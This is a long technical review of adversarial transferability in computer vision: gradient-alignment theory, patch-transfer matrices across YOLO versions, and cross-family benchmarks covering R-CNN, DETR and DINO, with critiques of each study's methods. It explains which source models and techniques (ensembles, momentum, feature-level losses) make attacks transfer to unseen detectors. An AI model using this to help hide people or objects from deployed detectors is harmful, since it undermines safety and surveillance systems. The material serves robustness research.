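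Here θ is the angle between the source and target gradients (in the training formulas, it stands for the model weights). In a white-box attack the source is the target, so cos θ = 1. If ε = 0.5 and the target gradient has length 4, the target's loss rises by 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2.0. With a different source for which cos θ = 0.1, the loss rises by only 0.2. If the gradients are perpendicular, the loss doesn't change, and if cos θ is negative, it falls slightly.

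The formula also shows why a weak transfer result is hard to interpret. A rise of 0.2 could come from a fragile target with a gradient of length 4 and a poorly aligned source, or from a target with a gradient of length 0.4 and a perfectly aligned source. The second target would be ten times less sensitive to a white-box attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that recognise faked images.

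Most attacks on detectors limit the largest change to any pixel, not the length of δ. The attacker then changes every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the source's gradient. Changing a pixel this way raises the target's loss if the target's gradient has the same sign there, and lowers it if the sign is opposite. If the pixels where the signs agree account for 60% of the target's total gradient (the sum of absolute values), the attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box effect.

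#### How well the formula predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each source on 5,900 different ones, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, each in a more complex and a simpler version. Attacks transferred better when the source's and target's gradients were more closely aligned. Transfer was measured as the target's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a white-box attack. Within each type of model, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings.

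Gradient sizes are only comparable within one type of model. The more complex logistic regression model had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. A tester therefore shouldn't use gradient size to rank the vulnerability of YOLOv3 and DETR.

Demontis and colleagues identified a further factor, the variability of the source's loss surface. The loss surface is the landscape of loss values that the attacker climbs while changing the image. If someone trains the source again on a new sample of the same kind of data, some of the hills stay in place and others move. They measured this as the variance of the loss at a given point over different training sets:

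$$V=\mathbb{E}[L_s^2]-\mathbb{E}[L_s]^2 .$$

A perturbation that raises the source model's loss only because of that model's particular training data probably won't raise the target's loss. Simpler models had smoother, more stable loss surfaces and were better sources on average. They worked about as well when trained on only a fifth of the data.

The derivation assumes that the loss rises linearly, but real attacks take many steps and the gradient changes at each one. It also ignores the limits on valid pixel values. Finally, it predicts a rise in loss, which does not always cause an error. Even a large rise does not change a detector's result if the object's score stays above the threshold and non-maximum suppression keeps the same box.

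In their ImageNet experiments, Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their five networks. These values are low but still above chance. Such networks usually take 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine below 0.003 in size. Even so, the formula predicts that a transferred attack has only 1% to 4% of the white-box effect. That fits the small changes, which hardly transferred, but it does not explain why changes of about 23 transferred so well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradient's direction changes greatly over such distances, so the angle at the clean image does little to predict where a long path ends.

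### Shared directions, boundaries and features

An attack can work without following the target's gradient exactly. In the example above, the best direction raises the loss by 2.0. If a rise of 0.4 is enough to cause an error, any direction with a cosine of at least 0.4/2.0 = 0.2 to the gradient works. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions (rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels) can all have a cosine of at least α to the gradient. For α = 0.2, one image can have up to 25 such directions. The more of them two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

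They used this result to count directions on MNIST. For two fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, they found on average 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the target in 89% of cases. For two convolutional networks, which are much closer to the backbones of most detectors, they found about 15 directions, of which only 2.24 transferred. The figure of 25 shared directions therefore comes from one pair of small networks and is weak evidence about networks in general.

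Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries. They moved a test image in a straight line until one model's prediction changed, then continued until the other's did. They compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network in three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, towards a real image of another class and towards a random image. For most pairs and directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either. Between two neural networks, the gap in the adversarial direction averaged 0.32, while the source model's boundary was about 1.64 from the image. An attacker who moves the image about 1.96 (1.64 + 0.32) in that direction will therefore often fool the target model as well. Szegedy and colleagues obtained the same effect by enlarging their perturbations.

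One explanation for why separately trained models have similar decision boundaries is that they learn the same patterns from the data. Some of these patterns, called non-robust features, predict the right label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Ilyas and colleagues (2019) with the finding that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, which makes them vulnerable to the same attacks. If this explanation is right, transfer depends on the data as much as on the architecture, and a shared training set such as COCO could make even very different detectors vulnerable to the same perturbation.

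Tramèr and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. They studied perturbations that push an image along the difference between the average images of two classes, which an attacker can compute from the data without any source model. Under certain assumptions about the data, such a perturbation fools every linear classifier that is accurate on the task, and it can fool more complex models too. But they also built a modified version of MNIST on which linear and quadratic models were both accurate and easy to attack directly, yet adversarial examples did not transfer between them.

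These explanations are compatible, since models that rely on the same fragile patterns will tend to have boundaries in similar places and gradients that partly agree. It is harder to predict which pairs of models will share the most. Liu and colleagues found that a common architecture gave no clear advantage. ResNet-50's accuracy was 17% on images computed on VGG-16, and 18% and 21% on images computed on its close relatives ResNet-152 and ResNet-101. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), however, reports strong transfer between close relatives, such as from the small vision transformer ViT-Tiny to the larger ViT-Base, and from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7. Testers sometimes choose source models for their similarity to the target, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites two studies that found similar perturbations across related architectures.

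The 2026 work on deepfake detectors suggests one reason for the conflicting results. A shared backbone mattered more for transfer with one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more with another. How well adversarial examples transfer between the same two models may therefore depend on the attack. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, since the experiments did not measure the models' gradients or internal features.

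### How attackers raise transfer

The easiest way to improve transfer is to continue the attack after the source model makes an error, maximising its loss within the perturbation budget. The result usually transfers better than the smallest successful change because it is farther past the decision boundary. Other methods try to remove the part of the perturbation that works only on the source model.

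Attacking several source models at once does this most directly. Suppose that every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all models and a private part, with all the private parts perpendicular to one another and to the common part. If the common part makes up a tenth of the squared length, the gradients of any two models have a cosine of 0.1. Now average the gradients of four sources. The common part stays the same while the private parts partly cancel, and the cosine with the gradient of a fifth, unknown model becomes

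$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1+0.9/4}}\approx 0.175 .$$

With ε = 0.5 and a target gradient of length 4, the rise in loss grows from 0.2 to 0.35. Even with unlimited sources, it could not exceed about 0.63, because the private part of the target's gradient would remain unknown. Real gradients won't divide so neatly into shared and private parts, but the example shows why extra sources help and why each one adds less than the last.

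In practice the gain can be larger. Liu and colleagues computed attacks on four of their networks and tested them on the fifth. With untargeted changes of about 17, smaller than in their single-source tests, the fifth network classified at most 6% of the images correctly. Targeted attacks used larger changes of about 30, and the fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images, compared with at most 5% for single-source attacks of similar size. Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose model and training data they did not know. It returned a label close to the chosen one for 18% of the images computed on four networks and 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone.

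Momentum applies a similar idea to the steps of a single attack. The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients, with older ones counting for less, and follows that sum instead of the latest gradient. Bumps in the source model's loss surface push the attack in different directions at different steps, so their effects tend to cancel, while a direction that persists over many steps builds up. An attacker can also randomly resize or shift the image, or mix in parts of other images, before computing each gradient. A pattern that raises the loss only at one exact position or scale then contributes little to the result. This should help against detectors in particular, since a modest change in image size was enough to weaken both TOG and R-AP. Another attack, LGV, directly addresses the variability of the loss surface by collecting several versions of the source model with slightly different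 weights.

Attackers can also optimise a feature-level loss, which measures how far the backbone's features move from their values on the clean image and ignores the final labels and scores. This makes sense when the source and target have different heads but share a backbone, or have backbones with the same pretraining. Damaged features can mislead any head that uses them, whereas a perturbation that depends on a quirk of the source's head won't work on a head without that quirk. The advantage shrinks if the target's backbone has learned quite different features.

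*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes changes to an image's pixels from changes to a network's internal representation of it. In its theoretical example, two networks give identical outputs for every image, but one's internal representation is a rotated copy of the other's. Any change to the pixels harms both networks equally. A change made directly to the internal representation will usually not harm the second network, because the rotation has changed which direction is harmful. In experiments with image classifiers, noise optimised on pixels transferred, while noise optimised on internal representations did not. A feature-level attack uses internal features to calculate its loss but still changes pixels, so the result does not rule out its transfer.

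### Large budgets and weak targets

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten theories of transfer and the experiments behind each one. They object that researchers tested most of these theories with unrealistically large perturbations and on models that were easy to fool. They recommend a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and by their count researchers tested only two of the ten theories with a strict enough budget. For five theories, the experiments did not target any adversarially trained models.

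They misdescribe two of the budgets in their list. They give the 0.25 of Goodfellow and colleagues as a total length, though it is the largest change to any pixel of an MNIST digit, and they give the 23 of Liu and colleagues as a number of changed pixels, though it is a root mean square. The corrected budgets still support the objection. If no pixel may change by more than 4, the root mean square cannot exceed 4 either, so the perturbations on ImageNet were nearly six times too large. The MNIST budget is easier to defend because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them after a change of 0.25.

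The perturbation budget affects conclusions about transfer. Szegedy and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found weak transfer with small perturbations and strong transfer with large ones. Large perturbations also cause errors unrelated to the source model. On ImageNet, random noise of the same size caused 14% to 33% of the errors that an attacker could hope for. Researchers who measure transfer with large perturbations need to subtract this effect, and a claim that attacks "transfer well" means little unless it includes the budget.

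The lack of defended targets is less of a problem for the theories themselves. Djilani and colleagues report that a defence from 2020 cut LGV's success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%, but the gradient formula is consistent with such a drop if adversarial training shrinks the target's gradients or turns them away from the source's. Some of the older experiments also included defended models. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the average gap between two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, which their perturbations of length 5 could still easily cross. That defence was simple and the perturbations were large, so the result does not carry over to modern defences and small perturbations.

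For object detection, the narrow range of architectures tested may be the more serious gap. The tests behind all ten theories in the list used fully connected or convolutional networks, and no transformers. The theories' explanations may well apply to DETR and DINO, but we can't use the measured cosines, boundary distances and shared directions to estimate how much an attack computed on a convolutional YOLO will damage a transformer detector.

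## Do attacks carry over from one YOLO version to another?

Patches often carry over between YOLO versions, but how well depends heavily on the model used to make them. In the broadest study, Bayer and colleagues (2024) tested every pairing of 28 real-time detectors as source and target. Later tests have added YOLO11, YOLO12 and YOLO26, usually with only one source model.

### The 28-detector matrix

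The 28 detectors belonged to six groups: YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. All used their developers' official weights, trained on COCO. For each detector, Bayer and colleagues made ten patches to hide people from it, 280 in all. They started each patch as 256 × 256 pixels of random noise and optimised it over 100 passes through INRIA Person, a small collection of photographs of people. During optimisation, they randomly changed the patch's size, colours, angle and perspective. They also adapted the score being minimised to suit each detector's outputs.

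They then tried each set of ten patches on all 28 detectors, which gives 784 combinations. They always centred the patch in a person's box and made its sides three-quarters as long as the box's shorter side. They used INRIA's test photographs and COCO photographs containing people, which tend to show more complex scenes.

A patch that size covers much of the person, so it could lower mAP just by hiding them. As a control, the team covered the same area with random noise or a flat shade of grey. Noise had a negligible effect on INRIA but lowered mAP much more on COCO. All the detectors were also sensitive to a flat grey halfway between black and white. The team suspect this is a side effect of training, since developers often use this grey to pad images or fill gaps when combining several photographs into one. A detector could learn that grey areas contain no objects, but the team didn't test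 this explanation.

Even a plain patch can lower a detector's score. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) put grey squares on about half the people in COCO photographs and at some random positions. YOLOv10b's average precision for people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 0.59 to 0.52. If an optimised patch reduced it to 0.42, only 0.10 of the 0.17 drop would be due to the pattern. The drops in the 2024 matrix are relative to the clean images, so they include the effect of covering people up.

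The 2024 paper calls its measure a "relative" mAP drop, but describes it as a plain difference, clean mAP minus mAP with the patch. The measure therefore doesn't adjust for differences in the targets' clean accuracy. This doesn't affect comparisons between patches on the same target, because the clean mAP is the same for all of them.

### Good and bad source models

The patches that caused the largest drops came from YOLOv9 and YOLOv10. Within a group, larger models usually produced more effective patches. Size was a less reliable guide across groups, and the large YOLOv7-e6e was an exception. Patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models, YOLOv8-n and YOLOv8-s, transferred much worse than the rest.

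These results differ from what Demontis and colleagues found with digit classifiers, where simpler models were better sources. One possible reason is that a patch has to work on many photographs under many random changes, which may already remove patterns that depend on a quirk of the source model. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many ways.

The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were also the hardest targets for patches from the other groups. Measuring the drop in mAP as a plain difference doesn't explain this, because large models normally have a higher clean mAP, and dividing by it would make them look even more robust.

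A patch from a large YOLOv10 transfers well to YOLO versions that a patch from YOLOv8-n hardly affects. A researcher who used only YOLOv8-n, perhaps because the small YOLOv8 models need little computing power, could easily conclude that patches hardly transfer between YOLO versions.

The team also looked for visible differences between patches that transferred well and patches that transferred poorly. They ran all 280 through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and plotted them so that patches with similar features appeared close together. Patches from the same group of detectors tended to cluster. Those from RT-DETR and YOLOv8-s lay farthest from the centre and transferred poorly. Colour was less informative, since the YOLOv8-s patches had roughly the same mix of colours as the whole set. This suggests that the weak patches contain different shapes or textures, though such plots can distort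 the distances between clusters.

The ranking of source models was much the same on COCO as on INRIA, even though the team had made every patch with INRIA photographs. The results for target models changed more, as the YOLOv7 models were much more sensitive to patches on COCO than on INRIA.

### Why YOLO-NAS looks robust to its own patches

The most important result for single-detector tests is that patches made on most of the other groups reduced YOLO-NAS's mAP more than patches made on YOLO-NAS itself did. The only exceptions were patches from RT-DETR and the two small YOLOv8 models. RT-DETR showed the same pattern, although it resisted patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better.

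Patches made on a large YOLOv10, without any information from YOLO-NAS, do more damage to YOLO-NAS than patches made on YOLO-NAS itself, even though a white-box attack should be the harder test. The white-box test causes only a fairly small drop in performance, so using it alone would overstate how robust YOLO-NAS is.

It also means that the white-box optimisation on YOLO-NAS failed to find patches that it could in principle have found, since all the patches had the same number of pixels and the team placed them in the same way. This may be a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give the attacker poor guidance although damaging inputs exist. The optimisation settings may also be responsible, because the team used the same learning rate and number of passes for all 28 detectors, and these may suit some much better than others. The matrix isn't enough to tell which explanation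 is right. One way to investigate would be to start the YOLO-NAS optimisation from a good YOLOv10 patch and see whether the patch improves.

Bayer and colleagues conclude that the YOLO-NAS architecture provides some robustness against these patches, and that YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 are the most robust. The comparison between patch sources is a reason for caution about the YOLO-NAS claim. The model's worst result in the matrix is better evidence of its robustness than its result against its own patches.

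Averages over many source models can also be misleading. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* covers 60 classifiers and 3,540 pairs of different models for each attack. It reports that a low success rate from one source, or a low average over a varied set of sources, can hide weaknesses that another source exposes. For YOLO-NAS, averaging in the weak patches from RT-DETR and YOLOv8-n would understate the damage that YOLOv10 patches can do.

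### Tests on YOLO11, YOLO12 and YOLO26

The 2024 matrix stops at YOLOv10. Bayer and colleagues (2026) made patches on YOLOv10b and tested them on 21 detectors from YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLO12. They report only averages over all 21, so the results don't show whether YOLO12 is harder to fool than YOLOv9. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on a powerful graphics card. At that rate, making 280 would take roughly 41 days, which helps explain why researchers rarely repeat a full matrix.

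*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports results for individual models. The attack imitates military camouflage by dividing a pattern into 256 cells, each with a fixed colour from a small palette. The attacker can move only the points that determine where the cells lie. The researchers optimised these patterns on YOLOv10b and applied them to the clothes of computer-generated people. As a control, they used patterns with the same colours but randomly placed cells.

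Compared with the random patterns, the optimised ones lowered average precision by about 0.37 on average across the YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLO12 models. On YOLOv10b itself, the drop was between 0.32 and 0.43 depending on the colours. The patterns therefore worked about as well on the other models as on their source. The drops for individual models varied widely:

| Target | Drop in average precision |
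|---|---|
| YOLOv9e | 0.18 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.27 |
| YOLOv9s | 0.50 |
| YOLOv10s | 0.51 |

YOLOv9e, a large model, was the most robust, while the small YOLOv9s was nearly the least robust. In this test, model size mattered at least as much as version number. The smallest models' average precision had less room to fall, because even with the random patterns it was about 0.20 lower than that of the largest models.

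The average of 0.37 applies to patterns that cover a person's clothes in synthetic images. When the researchers put similar patterns as square patches on people in COCO photographs, the drop was only 0.02 to 0.06, even on YOLOv10b. They also advise caution because all the patterns came from one source model, and they did not test printed versions.

YOLO26 appears in a test with a different purpose. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) concerns programs that cheat in online shooting games by using a detector to find opponents on the screen. The researchers propose that a game could briefly display a small patch that such a detector mistakes for a player, which would expose the cheat. They optimised patches on YOLO11m and showed the same ones to YOLO12m and YOLO26m. The table gives F1-scores in percent, which combine precision and recall. Higher scores mean that the patches triggered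 the detector more reliably:

| Patch size in pixels | YOLO11m (source) | YOLO12m | YOLO26m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 57 | 21 | 46 |
| 20 × 20 | 97–99 | 69 | 48 |
| 25 × 25 | 97–99 | 85 | 71 |
| 30 × 30 | 97–99 | 92 | 90 |

On the source model, all patches of 20 × 20 pixels or more were almost equally effective. Size mattered much more on the newer models, where only the largest patches worked nearly as well as on the source. A white-box test alone would have suggested that 20 × 20 pixels were enough. Larger patches did not always work better, as YOLO12m scored 84% with 15 × 15 patches but only 69% with 20 × 20 ones. The researchers suspect that the optimisation went poorly at 20 × 20.

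These patches create false detections, so their scores are not comparable with those for patches that hide people. No transfer test that includes RF-DETR, a recent real-time transformer detector, appears to have been published by October 2026. There also seems to be no study that develops attacks on each of YOLO11, YOLO12 and YOLO26 and tests them on all three.

### Weak transfer from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3

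An older experiment with a car had much less success. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to the back and side of a parked car and displayed patches made on YOLOv2. They filmed the car over an angle of 90 degrees, changing the patches as the camera moved. An attack succeeded in a video frame if the detector did not report a car. The team optimised three sets of patches, each to lower a different score, and tested them on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3:

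| Score that the patches lower | Success on YOLOv2 | Success on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 41.3% | 13.8% |
| Objectness score | 40% | 10.5% |
| Product of the two | 80% | 11.7% |

The patches that lowered the product were twice as successful as the others on YOLOv2, but had no advantage on YOLOv3. None of the attacks transferred to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN.

The averages for YOLOv3 combine two very different results. Hoory and colleagues report that the attack transferred very well when the camera was behind the car but poorly when it was at the side. The patches were also unreliable against YOLOv2, the model they were trained on. On a sunny day outdoors, the best set succeeded in only 23.2% of frames, compared with 80% in the underground car park where the team had developed them. The training images showed one car in one place, so they were far less varied than those used for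 the patches in the 2024 matrix. The low figures for YOLOv3 therefore don't show that YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 have little in common.

Other tests on old versions found stronger transfer. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch made on YOLOv5 to hide pedestrians succeeded in 87.05% of cases on YOLOv2. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports three attack scenarios. In two of them, attacks made on YOLOv3 succeeded on YOLOv5 in about 50% of cases, but in the other the rate was only 19.8%. Attacks made on YOLOv5 succeeded on YOLOv3 in 46.9% of cases in one of the first two scenarios and 20.7% in the last. For this pair, the success rate depended much more on the scenario than on which version the attack was made on.

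Researchers can also compare targets with an attack that doesn't use a source detector, so no target has the advantage of being unlike the source. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) describes a camouflage that makes an object in a 3D scene look like something else from certain viewpoints. When a stop sign looked like a clock, the attack succeeded in 48% of the tested views on YOLOv3, 48% on YOLOv5, 58% on YOLOv8 and 63% on YOLO11. When it looked like a soccer ball, the rates were 20%, 40%, 48% and 52%. On this task, the newer versions were at least as easy to fool as the older ones.

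### Shared training data

All the detectors in the 2024 matrix were trained on COCO, as were the 21 targets in the 2026 test of YOLOv10b patches. Bayer and colleagues call the 2026 test grey-box for this reason. Attacks could transfer well between these detectors because their architectures are similar, because they share training data, or both. We can't tell which from the matrix, since it includes no detectors trained on other data.

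In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks carry over between YOLO models that detect ships. They took a larger and a smaller model from each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, and trained each of the six on seven sets of images, made from three collections of ship photographs used singly and in every combination. They then used each of the resulting 42 detectors to attack all 42, including itself, which gave 1,764 pairings. The attack was the fabrication version of TOG, with ten steps and pixel changes of up to 8.

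When the source and target shared at least one collection, the effect of the attacks depended on the source architecture. The average relative drop in mAP was 12.8% for attacks computed on the larger YOLOv5, 12.7% for the larger YOLOv8, 10.1% for YOLOv3 and 8.0% for the small YOLOv3-tiny. When the source and target shared no collection, the team found no statistically significant difference between the six architectures (p = 0.76).

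Sources trained on all three collections also made stronger attacks than those trained on one, with an average drop of 11.2% compared with 9.4%. But every source trained on all three shares data with every target. Among pairs with no shared data, the amount of training data made no significant difference. More data may therefore have helped mainly by making overlap more likely.

The paper reports 432 combinations with shared data and 1,332 without, but these counts must be swapped. Only 12 of the 49 possible pairings of training sets have no collection in common, and with six architectures on each side, that makes 12 × 36 = 432 combinations without shared data. Most of the reported averages fit the labels, so the mistake seems to affect only the counts.

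It is harder to say how large the effect of shared data is. The average relative drops for sources trained on a single collection were:

| Collection used to train the source | All targets | Targets with no shared data |
|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 7.4% |

Excluding targets that share data with the source removes most of the effect for ABOships-PLUS sources but none of it for SeaShips sources. This is partly because ABOships-PLUS contains many small boats that blend into the background, and Manasut and colleagues found that detectors trained and tested on it lost more accuracy under attack in general. The exclusion removes these detectors when the source is trained on ABOships-PLUS but leaves many of them in when it is trained on SeaShips. A cleaner comparison would keep the target fixed and change only the data used to train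 the source.

The comparison of architectures has similar problems. The group with shared data includes the 42 white-box attacks, which were much stronger and raise its averages. The statistical tests also treat the 1,764 results as independent, although each detector appears in many of them, so the p-values overstate the evidence. All 42 detectors started from weights trained on COCO, so even the pairs with "no shared data" had a good deal in common.

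Still, an earlier experiment had a similar result. Staff and colleagues (2021) used TOG to attack detectors whose training sets overlapped to different degrees, and found that attacks transferred better when the overlap was greater. Developers who train a YOLO model only on private images may therefore be somewhat safer from transferred attacks than those who use the public COCO weights. Most developers start from the public weights and then train further on their own images, as Manasut and colleagues did, and the ship experiment doesn't show how much protection that provides.

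## Do attacks carry over between YOLO, R-CNN and transformer detectors?

Some attacks work almost as well on other detector families, while others hardly carry over at all. The first researchers to test this reached opposite conclusions, largely because they used perturbations of very different sizes. In a February 2026 benchmark that applied the same attacks to seven detectors, the choice of attack mattered more than the target's family. One transformer detector, DINO, lost much less accuracy than the others.

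### Early results that disagreed

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) tried to hide stop signs from Faster R-CNN. They filmed 22 approaches to real signs and took five frames from each video. They optimised a single pattern that lowered the average stop-sign score across the frames from 12 of the videos. They then inserted the pattern into the signs in all the frames and tested the altered frames on both Faster R-CNN and YOLO9000, a second-generation YOLO detector.

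Lu and colleagues conclude that these images transfer to YOLO and fool it about half the time, but their counts show a weaker effect overall. Across three patterns, Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 248 of 260 altered frames, while YOLO missed it in 75 (29%). YOLO missed 57 of 104 when the sign stood in front of trees, which fits their claim, but only 18 of 156 when it stood against the sky. They don't report how often YOLO found the unaltered signs, so some of these misses may have nothing to do with the attack. When they made a barely visible change to a single image, Faster R-CNN missed the sign but YOLO still detected it.

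They also printed the patterns and stuck them on a real sign. In the most successful case, with trees behind the sign, Faster R-CNN found it in 1 of 35 frames and YOLO in 4 of 35. Faster R-CNN found a smaller, unaltered sign nearby in 29 of 35. The pattern on the altered sign was so extreme that nobody would mistake it for a normal sign.

*DPatch* (2018) reported that patches transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. Its test for transfer was loose, since a patch made on YOLO counted as transferable if Faster R-CNN could not correctly detect the object in the image. A more basic problem is that the attack did not keep the patch within the range of valid pixel values, according to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), so the result was not an actual image. Values far outside that range may disturb almost any network, whichever model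 the attacker used to compute them.

The TOG images that Chow and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN in 2020 had almost no effect on SSD or YOLOv3. Images computed on other detectors did better. The table gives the relative mAP drops in percent, which follow from the mAP figures they report:

| Source | YOLOv3 (Darknet) | YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
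| YOLOv3 (Darknet) | 99.3 | 16.3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SSD300 | 31.8 | 40.4 | 98.9 | 51.4 | 25.2 |
| SSD512 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 23.8 | 99.1 | 46.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 96.1 |

Adversarial images computed on an SSD worked better against the MobileNet version of YOLOv3 than images computed on the other YOLOv3. The direction of transfer made an even bigger difference. Images computed on SSD512 removed almost half of Faster R-CNN's mAP, while images computed on Faster R-CNN removed about 2% of SSD512's. A test in only one direction could therefore have suggested either that SSD and Faster R-CNN share weaknesses or that they don't, depending on which direction was tested.

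### Perturbation size, resolution and shared parts

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in perturbation size. Lu and colleagues' small changes did not fool YOLO, but their large ones sometimes did. When Chow and colleagues computed UEA and TOG attacks on Faster R-CNN, UEA did far more damage to SSD and YOLOv3, partly because its largest pixel changes were about ten times as big. Larger perturbations also carried over better in experiments on image classifiers.

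Image size also helps explain why the attack was weaker on SSD300. Faster R-CNN took images of 600 × 600 pixels and SSD300 took images of 300 × 300, so the attacked images had to be shrunk for SSD300. Chow and colleagues ran the same Faster R-CNN on smaller copies of the TOG images and found that shrinking alone removed most of the attack's effect. At 300 × 300, the detector's mAP was 50.15%, which is 23% lower than the 65.33% it scored on clean images of that size. At the original size, the attack lowered mAP by 96%.

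SSD512's resistance is harder to explain by image size. At 500 × 500 pixels, close to the size SSD512 uses, the same images still reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 78%, but they reduced SSD512's by only 2.2%. Most of the protection must therefore have come from differences between the two networks.

Faster R-CNN, SSD300 and SSD512 all used VGG16 as their backbone in these experiments, but this did not make attacks from Faster R-CNN transfer to the SSDs. UEA is a more direct test, because its image generator was trained partly to corrupt the backbone's features and was expected to work on any detector with the same backbone. UEA lowered mAP by 38% on SSD300 and 40% on SSD512, compared with 38% on YOLOv3 with Darknet and 56% on YOLOv3 with MobileNet. The detectors that shared the VGG16 backbone did not lose more mAP than the others. One likely reason is that training a detector also changes its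 backbone's weights, so two backbones of the same design can end up with different features.

### Seven detectors under the same attacks

Most of these early tests used detectors that differed in training data, image size and code all at once. Winter and colleagues removed some of these differences. They took seven detectors from the MMDetection library, all trained on COCO, and attacked the photographs of the VOC 2007 test set. They left out patches and physical attacks, and chose four attacks that change the whole image:

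- CAA aims to mislabel objects. It uses information about which objects usually appear together and where. The team computed it on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN at the same time.
- EBAD also aims to mislabel objects and combines several source models. It repeatedly queries a "victim" model and adjusts how much each source contributes until the victim makes the error.
- OSFD distorts the features that the source computes from the image. It suppresses the features that matter most for the objects, amplifies neighbouring ones and accepts any errors that result. The team computed it separately on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.
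- Phantom Sponges adds one fixed perturbation to every image, which the team computed on YOLOv3.

Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by also outlining each object. Here its backbone was Swin-T, a small version of the Swin transformer. DINO had the much larger Swin-L.

The table gives the relative mAP drops in percent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. CAA and EBAD ran with ε set to 30. An asterisk marks results on a model that the attacker used to compute the attack:

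| Target | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD (victim YOLOv3) | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
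| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

The EBAD column's label lists only YOLOv3, but Faster R-CNN was also a source model. The 72.5% drop on Faster R-CNN is therefore not evidence that EBAD transfers from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN.

Phantom Sponges, which the table omits, had a weak effect that was similar on most of the detectors. It lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 16.0% and that of FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOX by 17% to 19%. Mask R-CNN's mAP fell by 10.9% and DINO's by 2.3%. The attack adds false detections and is designed to preserve the real ones, so mAP understates its effect.

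### Two attacks that look equal on YOLOv3

A researcher who tested only YOLOv3 would find almost no difference between CAA and OSFD, and might even prefer CAA. CAA lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 92.1%, and OSFD computed on YOLOv3 lowered it by 91.3%.

Five of the other detectors were not a source for either attack: FCOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO. On these, the average drop for CAA is

$$\frac{41.2+54.7+15.8+10.6+3.8}{5}\approx 25\%,$$

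and for OSFD it is

$$\frac{92.6+89.5+85.5+84.3+27.3}{5}\approx 76\%.$$

OSFD did three times as much damage on average. It caused the larger drop on all five detectors, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of them are in the benchmark, though the averages do. OSFD also lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 90.7% without using that model, while CAA, which did use it, lowered mAP by 95.7%.

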